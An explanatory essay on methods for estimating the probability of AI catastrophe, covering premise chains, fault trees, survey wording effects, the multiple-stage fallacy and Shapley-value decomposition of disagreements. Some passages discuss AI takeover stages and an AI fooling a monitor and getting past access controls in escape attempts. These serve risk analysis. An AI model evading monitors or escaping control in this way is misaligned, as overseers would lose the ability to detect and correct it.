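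Soares gives an example with three requirements for survival: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. If these requirements have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of meeting all three is 22.5%. He chose these figures to show the structure and didn't endorse them.

The choice of structure can matter more than the individual probabilities. In fault-tree terms, Carlsmith's premises form an AND gate, while Soares's possible failures form an OR gate. The table gives the results for three failures with a 20% chance each, with and without independence.

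| Relationship between the failures | All three happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| A single cause produces all three | 20% | 20% |
| No two can happen together | 0% | 60% |

If the three failures are independent, the risk of catastrophe is below 1% when all three are required and almost 50% when any one is enough. The two figures are closer if the failures share a cause.

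Carlsmith had tried to guard against effects of wording by restating his premises as reasons for safety, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replied that the restatement kept the same structure, since any one of the six reasons would still be enough for safety. He wanted people to list everything a catastrophe requires, then everything survival requires, and reconcile the two results. He also thought that long chains bias people towards low estimates.

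Carlsmith answered that some events do require many things to happen, such as lightning striking you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He also doubted that all three of Soares's requirements were necessary, because a mediocre research community might still solve an easy alignment problem. Suppose people are certain to survive if they meet all three requirements, and have a 40% chance if they miss any. Their overall chance is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or 53.5%. On these assumptions, the 22.5% chance of meeting all three requirements is a minimum for survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is a minimum for catastrophe.

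The two men also disagreed about how far the true risk exceeds Carlsmith's minimum. Carlsmith thought nearly every story of an AI takeover includes his last three premises. He could imagine exceptions to his second and third premises, such as people mishandling an easy alignment problem, but doubted these exceptions made up as much as half the risk. If they did, his original total would be about 10% instead of 5%.

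### Lifland's objection

Lifland thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach safety instead of how a catastrophe might happen. The goal would be a world in which nobody is likely to deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity, much as players of a strategy board game often aim for a position from which they are almost sure to win. Lifland argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture particular AI systems and underestimate how many people might deploy one.

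For example, if twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A reader who imagines one typical developer may consider the danger small, but the fourth premise covers every developer over almost five decades.

Carlsmith replied that asking about success would make the question too broad, because an estimate of the chance of a good future would have to account for misuse of safe AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and merely mediocre futures. He accepted that his report could have put more emphasis on the need for a world in which nobody deploys such systems. Lifland answered that people can ask which arrangements would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. This narrower question avoids most of the difficulty Carlsmith raised, and a government could use the answer to judge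 whether a treaty covers enough developers.

### Shared causes in a chain

Carlsmith warned that people judging a later premise may struggle to imagine that the earlier ones are true, and so underestimate how closely the premises are related.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be good or bad at managing AI, and has three safeguards. Each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing if the world is good at managing AI and an 80% chance if it is bad, so its overall chance of failing is 50%. Multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three fail is 0.8% in the good case and 51.2% in the bad one, which averages to 26%. The correct figures to multiply are the chances that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed, which are 50%, 68% and 76%. They rise because each failure is evidence that the world is bad at managing AI.

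Carlsmith proposes making the shared cause its own premise. An analyst would estimate how likely the world is to manage AI badly, then estimate the risk if it does and if it doesn't. Carlsmith suggests general incompetence and a very rapid increase in AI capabilities as possible shared causes. He sees less reason to expect a link between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives.

Other shared causes are more concrete. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may not stay isolated if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. If banks, hospitals and power companies all used one model, a single fault could affect them all at once, including those people would need during the recovery.

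### A tree that covers every case

A chain leaves out any catastrophe that doesn't fit its premises. A tree can avoid this by dividing all possibilities into cases that don't overlap. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an interactive tree that his team built at AI Safety Camp in 2026. Users choose an event and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and enter probabilities at four branchings:

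- Does AI make the event more likely?
- If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
- If it comes from one system, does that system have an internal model of the danger it is causing?
- If it has such a model, does it expect the event to happen?

If a nuclear power put a missile-detection program in charge of retaliation, the program could be dangerous even if it had no model of the danger. The tree's last branch separates an AI that expects a disaster from one that causes it by mistake. Herrington's team hadn't thought much about mistakes by otherwise aligned AI before drawing the tree, and considered them significantly more likely afterwards.

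The tree branches into five cases. The user estimates the risk in each, and the program applies the law of total probability. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Probability of the case | Risk in that case | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make a catastrophe more likely | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Danger mainly from several AI systems | 42% | 10% | 4.2% |
| One system, no model of the danger | 2.8% | 5% | 0.1% |
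| One system that expects the catastrophe | 12.6% | 30% | 3.8% |
| One system that doesn't expect it | 12.6% | 10% | 1.3% |

The total is about 10%. The program also calculates how sensitive this total is to each input, as a derivative. Raising the risk from several AI systems by ten percentage points would add 4.2 points to the total, because that case has a 42% probability. Raising the risk from a system with no model by the same amount would add less than 0.3 points.

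Users who are unsure can enter ranges. One setting combines the ends of the ranges to find the lowest and highest possible totals. The other treats each range as running from the 10th to the 90th percentile and simulates many combinations, drawing each input independently. Herrington generally recommends the simulation, but its range of totals will be too narrow if one mistake affects several inputs. For example, someone who underestimates how hard alignment is will probably enter figures that are too low both for a single AI system and for several. The program can also show which input to narrow to reduce the uncertainty in the total, and compare two users' trees.

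Readers complained that the tree left out the questions they cared about most, such as how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk seriously or agree to a ban. Some thought the questions about the AI's internal model and expectations were irrelevant. Herrington's team, which had wanted a framework that people with any view of AI could accept, replied that some parts of a shared framework will be meaningless to some users and essential to others.

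The complaint is reasonable. Any set of cases that covers every possibility exactly once will give a valid total, but some divisions are much more informative. Splitting the future by whether governments agree to a ban might separate a 3% risk from a 20% risk. If a split leaves a 10% risk on both sides, learning which side is true doesn't change the risk estimate. Users can still account for alignment difficulty, but only within their estimate for each case. If an experiment showed that alignment was harder than they thought, they would have to revise several figures by hand.

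### Classifying routes to extinction

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use a different tree to classify ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman has since set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on the problem, according to Gowers (2026) in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*

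Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios into five categories by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who: unintentional killing, and intentional killing by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI itself. In their unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights and dominate the economy. Farmland becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, and most people starve. In the state scenario, countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and a series of border violations escalates into a world war. In the institutional scenario, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own staff.

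Some disasters fit more than one category, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each to the first one on their list that applies. The probabilities of the categories can then be added without double counting, but the order affects how much of the risk appears to come from AI itself. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a disaster that only states intend, a 2% chance of one that only an AI intends, and a 4% chance of one that both intend, for a total of 9%. States come before AI on the list, so they account for 7% and AI for 2%. If AI came first, it would account for 6% and states for 3%.

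The classification includes no probabilities and leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, but it shows how much a narrower estimate omits. Carlsmith's 5%, for example, doesn't cover a company's deliberate release of a pathogen, because he excluded disasters in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. Critch and Tsimerman note that survival requires preventing all five kinds of disaster. This supports Soares's point about structure, but it doesn't show that any of the five is likely.

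### Reactor-style assessment of AI

Several groups have tried to adapt the methods of reactor analysts to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible routes from the system to a harm, and work backwards from harms to the features of the system that would make them possible. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

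The estimates are broad bands, such as one for each factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Wallace's 2% and Carlsmith's 5% would both fall in the 1% to 10% band. Losing that distinction seems acceptable because Carlsmith's own central estimate moved across the whole band with his mood.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists historical data, component tests and expert judgement as the sources of the figures in a nuclear risk assessment. AI assessors have much less historical data and component testing to draw on. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with generators and electrical transformers. Assessors can still test a complete system, examine its internal workings and study how similar systems have behaved in use. The table shows the extent of such measurements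 at each stage of a possible takeover.

| Stage | What people can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is capable of it | Results of tests, including tests with tools | Whether the tests revealed everything it can do |
| The AI attempts it | Rule-breaking in trials and ordinary use | Whether it would act differently with a real chance of success |
| Safeguards fail | Share of staged attempts that get through | Whether real attempts would resemble the staged ones |
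| Damage spreads | Losses from past accidents and cyberattacks | How governments and companies would respond to a much larger failure |
| People can't regain control | Recovery from smaller disasters | Whether the loss is permanent, and how bad it would be |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about the later stages, which depend more on judgement. Better tests of AI models would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

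AI also creates a kind of shared cause that reactor analysts don't have to consider, because a broken pump doesn't look for weaknesses in the next pump. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of staged escape attempts and access controls fail to stop 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attempts get past both. But an AI that has learned enough about a company's security to fool the monitor may also know how to get past the controls. If it does so half the time after fooling the monitor, 2.5% of attempts get past both, five times as many. An AI system might also find and exploit failures that its assessors never listed.

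Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They similarly concluded that the reactor method works best when analysts can specify the possible failures in advance, which isn't possible for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those methods are.

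One of the proposals they compare uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with arrows showing which events affect the probabilities of others. An analyst can enter a shared cause once and draw arrows from it to every safeguard it weakens. When new evidence about that cause arrives, the network updates all the affected probabilities together, so the analyst doesn't have to revise each one by hand, as Herrington's tree requires.

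The network can still require 32 probabilities for an event with five yes-or-no causes, one for each combination, and experts struggle to supply them reliably. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks for unprecedented events because they don't require a history of catastrophes. It describes the inputs as structured expert assessments of plausible ranges, not measured frequencies. A network can combine these judgements consistently but can't make them more accurate.

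As well as using probabilities, the nuclear industry checks whether plants can withstand a limited set of accidents, without estimating how likely those accidents are. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show that its safeguards would hold against a model that knew how they worked and was trying to escape. The developer could run that test without first agreeing with anyone on the chance that a model would try to escape.

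## How wording and splitting change the numbers people give

Most people work out a probability of catastrophe only when asked, so their answer can depend on the wording of the question, the form of the reply and the number of parts they have to consider. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1970s, mostly with everyday subjects such as car trouble and causes of death. Similar effects appear in forecasts about AI.

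### Four questions for AI researchers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers varied its questions partly to find out how much wording matters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random, and a broader question about the long-run effects of AI. The means for the three extinction questions come from the 2024 preprint of the same title.

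| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| AI that outperforms people at every task has "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

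Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, and both medians were the same in the 2022 survey. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves.

The medians make the difference look larger than it is. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump from 5% straight to 10%. Here it did so because the share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%. The means are 3.2 percentage points apart, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

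Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Journalists could have quoted 10% from the same survey, and neither figure was for extinction alone.

Wording made a much bigger difference to dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates were so far apart, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon.

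Answers also depended on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. Researchers asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task gave a date 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities by fixed years reached 50% only after 34 years. A risk estimate that multiplies the chance that such AI arrives by the chance that it causes a catastrophe will therefore depend on which question was used to estimate the arrival date.

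### One in fifty or one in thirty million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey of 912 college graduates. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked the same group again, this time showing them ten events of known probability, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People now answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

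The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for AI had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, by a factor of 600,000.

The institute changed the form of the answer and added examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People who answer in percentages may treat 1% as the lowest sensible answer, while people who see a list of rare events may pick the rarest to mean "very unlikely". Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that several respondents in a follow-up picked the rarest event for this reason. When the institute removed the rarest examples, they chose the rarest remaining one. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing one group the rare examples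 as percentages and asking another group for odds while showing it only common events.

Neither set of answers looks reliable. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets alone at about one in a million per century, many times the graduates' second estimate for extinction from all causes. But percentages can be a poor guide to what people mean. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI before putting the chance of extinction at about 15%.

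The graduates' view of how much AI contributes to the risk changed much less. Their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. One experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may be better at comparing risks than at putting a number on each.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. These groups would probably change their answers less, since many of them already had considered views and more practice with probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought a lot about the extinction question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If thinking about small probabilities always lowered people's estimates, we would expect the opposite. But worried people may think about the question more.

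Karger proposes testing different ways of asking for probabilities on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, and then using the most accurate one for catastrophes. That would correct mistakes people make with small numbers, but it couldn't supply missing knowledge about AI.

Surveys that all use percentages can also disagree. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median US respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, compared with the graduates' 2%. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was about 1%.

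### The same question for language models

Kauk and AIRO differed in almost every part of their method, though their results look similar. Kauk's median was 10%, from 241 language models answering the survey's general question. AIRO's forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe were 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

| | Kauk | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Death of at least 10% of the population, with a separate question on disempowerment |
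| Deadline | None | From six months ahead to 2100 |
| Role of AI | AI advances cause the outcome | AI is the proximate cause |
| Models | 241 models from 33 developers | Four leading models, one per family |
| Information | No web access | Each model chooses its own web searches |
| Reply | Probability, 90% interval, most likely cause and brief explanation | Probability, short rationale and main sources |
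| Timing | Five runs, all started on November 6 | Weekly; these figures are from September 10 |
| Combined figure | Median of the models' five-run averages | Median of four forecasts |

Removing the deadline should raise a probability, but neither project's event contains the other's, so we can't predict which project's figure should be higher.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% at $16. Four leading models might therefore have answered Kauk's question with more than 10%.

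Kauk's prompt also listed four possible causes of an AI catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and automated warfare. Kauk varied the order of the causes but gave every model the list, so we can't tell whether the list affected the probabilities. Kauk also didn't try asking for odds, giving rare events as reference points, or wording the question differently. The models might be as sensitive to these changes as the graduates were, or hardly sensitive. A clean comparison would put both projects' questions to the same models on the same day, with and without web searches.

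### Listing causes raises the total

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, may explain why researchers gave a higher probability when the question mentioned a loss of control. Tversky and Koehler argue that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

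P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. Suppose the evidence that comes to mind gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 1 and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" a support of 9. The judged probability of catastrophe is then 1/10, or 10%. If listing possible disasters doubles the support for catastrophe, the probability rises to 2/11, or 18%, even though nobody has learned anything new.

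In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, listing specific causes of death raised the total probability people gave, whether it had been too low or too high. One group put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Another group gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes, for a total of 73%, which was closer to the true share of over 90%. But listing unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide, raised their total from 32% to 53%, when the true share was below 10%.

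The choice of examples also affects people's estimates. In 2004 the psychologist Steven Sloman and colleagues found that mentioning unlikely examples can lower the estimate for a whole category, because people think about those examples and neglect the likely ones. A list of far-fetched AI disasters could therefore lower people's estimates of the overall risk from AI.

### Missing branches and convenient categories

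People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the tree without several major branches, such as the ignition system. Going by the first group's answers, the second group should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only about 14%. Experienced mechanics weren't much better at noticing the gaps.

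Kaplan and Garrick's category for accidents that nobody has thought of is easy to add, but its probability is hard to estimate. Someone who sees a diagram of four routes to an AI catastrophe may put 5% on "other" without considering how many routes the diagram omits.

In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that the probabilities people give depend on how the possibilities are split into categories. They suggested that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

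To see how large the effect could be, suppose someone has thought carefully and believes the probability of catastrophe is 5%, but their answers are a weighted average of that belief (80%) and an equal split among the categories (20%).

| Categories on offer | Equal division gives catastrophe | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 14% |
| One catastrophe category; four harmless ones | 20% | 8% |
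| Four kinds of catastrophe; no catastrophe | 80% | 20% |

The AI researchers' answers fit this pattern. When they divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave the worst one 9% on average. Almost the same group averaged about 17% on a separate question about extinction or disempowerment. The medians were much closer, so the gap in averages came mainly from people with high estimates. Other explanations are possible, since people dividing up 100% must also leave room for good outcomes.

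Answer ranges may influence people too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) adapted the survey's general question for the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with "roughly a coin flip" (40–60%) in the middle. The median answer before the talk was in the middle range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the ranges.

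### When splitting improves accuracy

In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong studied whether splitting a question into parts helps people estimate quantities with known answers. To guess how many cigarettes people in a country smoke in a year, for example, someone can estimate the number of smokers and multiply it by the number each smokes. Reanalysing two earlier studies, they found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but didn't help on six others. Their own experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, had similar results. Where the quantity was more familiar, splitting often made the estimates worse.

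The chance of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, but this evidence may not apply to it. Someone who guesses too many smokers may also guess too few cigarettes for each, so the errors partly cancel. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so if the true probability of a step is 98%, people can overestimate it by at most 2 percentage points but underestimate it by far more. Multiplying the estimates for many such steps compounds the underestimates.

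Six steps at 95% each multiply to 74%, at 90% each to 53%, and at 80% each to 26%. Someone who gives 80% because 95% sounds overconfident changes each step only modestly but cuts the total by almost two-thirds.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this effect to argue against splitting predictions into long chains. His main example is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but bettors in prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%, and he went on to win it.

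Yudkowsky thinks forecasters who use such chains make three mistakes. They don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump also skipped Silver's final stage, a fight at the party convention, because he won so many delegates in the primaries.

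The result alone is weak evidence against Silver's 2%, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The change after four stages is more informative, and a simple model can explain it. Suppose there was initially a 10% chance that Trump had deep support among Republican voters, and his chance of passing each stage was 90% if he had it and 30% if he didn't. His initial chance of passing all six was then 5.4%. After he had passed four, the chance that he had deep support would be 90%, and his chance of passing the other two would be 74%. I chose these figures to match the markets, but they show how a low forecast at the start can be reasonable even if the forecaster badly underestimates the later stages.

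Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, defended splitting in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) a ridiculous example of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and saw only one plausible route to revival. He also denied looking for reasons to reject cryonics, saying he had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

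He accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that it is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened, and that his original list had so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of preventing revival. Ten such categories at 13% each would produce that figure.

Kaufman's main defence was that splitting makes people think through the steps. Someone who gives a single probability may make the same mistakes, but nobody else can see where. He added that businesses often predict sales by multiplying the share of people who pass each step towards a purchase, which works much better than guessing the total. This is good evidence for splitting when people can measure each step, but they mostly can't do that for an AI catastrophe. A reader of Yudkowsky's post who had taken part in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters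 split questions all the time. Another reader objected that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" lets people dismiss an argument just because it has stages, without finding a mistake in it.

Pessimists can misuse long chains as easily as sceptics can. If survival requires six steps, each with an 80% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 74%. Multiplying cautious probabilities makes the outcome at the end of a long chain look unlikely, whether that is catastrophe or survival.

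### Checking an estimate

Forecasters can look for these errors by estimating the total probability directly before they split it, then comparing that estimate with the product of the step probabilities. Kokotajlo's direct estimate, for example, was well above the product of his answers to Carlsmith's six premises. Such a gap could mean that the step probabilities are too low or that the chain leaves out some routes to catastrophe.

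A forecaster can work out how much each explanation would have to account for. If the direct estimate is 20% and six steps multiply to 5%, the gap is 15 percentage points. Suppose the forecaster thinks other routes add 5 points. For the direct estimate to be right, the six steps would then have to multiply to 15%, which means raising the typical step from 61% to 73%. If those higher figures seem unreasonable, the direct estimate is probably too high.

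Another test is to merge neighbouring steps. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps should give 64% to each of the three merged pairs. If they give each pair 80% instead, their overall probability rises from 26% to 51%, so their answers depend partly on the number of questions.

Forecasters can also estimate the chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen by listing, from scratch, what survival would require. This is more useful than turning each premise into its opposite, which may reveal little, as Soares complained when Carlsmith tried it. If the new list gives a 50% chance of survival and the original chain gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, the two add up to 55% instead of 100%, and the forecaster has to revise at least one of them.

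A forecaster can check for effects of wording by writing the answer both as a percentage and as odds, and by comparing it with risks of known size. Someone who is comfortable with "2%" but not with "1 in 50" hasn't settled on a probability yet.

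## Calculating which premise a disagreement rests on

Two people can give the same overall probability for different reasons, as Wallace and the anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report did. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe by 2040 at 10%. Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that it arrives by then and a 50% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, while Ben puts these chances at 80% and 12.5%.

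Comparing the steps one by one is enough to uncover a disagreement like this. When the totals also differ, people can calculate how much of the gap comes from each step.

### Log-ratio shares in a chain

The probabilities in a chain multiply, so it makes sense to measure the gap between two totals as a ratio. If one person gives the premises a₁, a₂ and a₃, with a product of A, and another gives them b₁, b₂ and b₃, with a product of B, taking logarithms turns the ratio of the products into a sum:

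ln(A/B) = ln(a₁/b₁) + ln(a₂/b₂) + ln(a₃/b₃)

Each premise's share of the gap is its own term divided by the total, ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) / ln(A/B).

Carlsmith's appendix condenses his six premises into three. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned these three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. We can group Carlsmith's six figures to match by multiplying 80% by 40% for the second premise, and 65%, 40% and 95% together for the third.

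| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 | 10% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 32% | 95% | 3.0 | 40% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, which is an existential catastrophe | 25% | 95% | 3.8 | 50% |
| All three | 5% | 77% | 15 | 100% |

The short version has no separate premise about incentives to build APS systems, so we had to choose where to count Carlsmith's 80% for incentives. Counting it under the third premise instead of the second changes the last two shares to 32% and 58% and leaves the first at 10%. Either way, the two men disagreed mostly about what would happen once such systems were feasible. If Carlsmith had accepted Soares's 85% for the first premise and changed nothing else, his total would have risen only from 5.1% to 6.7%.

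Soares's comments give reasons to treat the shares as approximate. He thought 77% was a bit too low, partly because some catastrophes wouldn't satisfy all three premises, which the shares can't account for. He also used a broader concept of dangerous AI than Carlsmith did, and warned that this might explain some of their apparent disagreement.

The 10% share may also understate how much the timing of AI matters. Soares said that most of his hope for survival came from possibly having more time than he expected, and that he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Evidence of a long delay might therefore also lower his figures for the later premises, which the calculation holds fixed.

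A premise's share of a disagreement can be negative. Suppose a pessimist gives a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does, while an optimist gives 90% and 10%. Their total probabilities of catastrophe are 30% and 9%. Arrival has a share of −34% and catastrophe given arrival has a share of 134%, because the pessimist considers arrival less likely than the optimist does. If the pessimist adopted the optimist's 90%, the pessimist's total would rise to 45%, and the gap would widen from 21 to 36 percentage points.

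Ana and Ben's logarithms add up to zero, so the shares are undefined and only the separate ratios are useful. The method also fails if one person gives a premise 0%, because the ratio is then infinite.

### Swapping values in a tree

A tree adds up several cases, so logarithms can't separate its parts in this way. People can instead put one person's value into the other's tree and see how far the total moves. Take a small tree that splits the future by whether governments restrict AI:

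| | Chance of restrictions | Risk with them | Risk without them | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 20% | 5% | 50% | 41% |
| Optimist | 80% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

If the pessimist adopts the optimist's estimate of the chance of restrictions, the total falls from 41% to 14%. Also adopting the optimist's estimate of the risk without restrictions lowers it to 6%. In this order, the chance of restrictions accounts for 27 points of the 35-point gap and the risk without them accounts for 8. But if the pessimist changes the risk estimate first, the total falls from 41% to 9%, and the chance of restrictions accounts for only the last 3 points. The order matters because the chance of restrictions affects the total much more for someone who thinks unrestricted AI is very dangerous.

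In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of how to divide a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else has already joined. His solution, now called the Shapley value, averages each member's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. Here, the chance of restrictions accounts for 15 points, the average of 27 and 3, and the risk without restrictions accounts for 20, the average of 32 and 8. Together they add up to the full 35 points.

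The same problem arises in a chain if people measure the gap in percentage points. Raising the first premise from 65% to 85% adds 1.6 points to the final probability if the other figures are Carlsmith's, but 18 points if they are Soares's. Averaging over all six orders in which the premises can be changed attributes about 8, 29 and 34 points to the three premises. These proportions of the gap are close to the log-ratio shares.

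The interactive tree from AI Safety Camp compares two users, A and B, by swapping one input at a time. For each input, a green bar shows how far A's total would move towards B's if A adopted B's value, and an amber bar shows the reverse. In one example from Herrington, A puts the risk from several AI systems at 10% and B puts it at 15%. A's total would move 2.2 points if A adopted B's figure, and B's would move 2.4 points if B adopted A's. The effects differ because A gives the case with several AI systems a probability of about 44% and B gives it about 48%.

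A bar points left if agreeing on that input would widen the gap. Herrington explains that this can happen when A is more pessimistic than B about everything except one input, as the pessimist above was about everything except arrival. Two people who settle such a question may find their totals further apart, but they have still made progress, because their remaining disagreement is easier to see.

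With only two disputed inputs, an input's Shapley value is the average of its green and amber bars. With more, the average must also include swaps made after some, but not all, of the other inputs have changed. The full tree's nine inputs can be swapped in 362,880 orders, but these produce only 512 different mixtures of the two people's values, so a computer could calculate the averages almost instantly.

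Shapley values divide the gap consistently, but they don't predict how anyone would change their mind. Some of the mixtures are views nobody holds. For example, if the optimist expects restrictions because dangerous behaviour would be easy to spot, a pessimist who came to agree about restrictions would probably also lower their estimate of the risk without restrictions. The tree's built-in profiles of well-known people also call for caution, because an AI model estimated them from public statements and the people themselves haven't endorsed them.

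### The value of information

Swapping values shows where two people disagree now. To find out which future events would change their minds, they need to say how likely each event is and what they would believe afterwards. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses two measures for this. Value of information is how far, on average, learning the answer to a question should move one person's probability. Value of discrimination is how far it should narrow the gap between two people's probabilities.

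Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. In this example, A and B answer the same questions about both:

| | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the crux occurs | 50% | 10% | – |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
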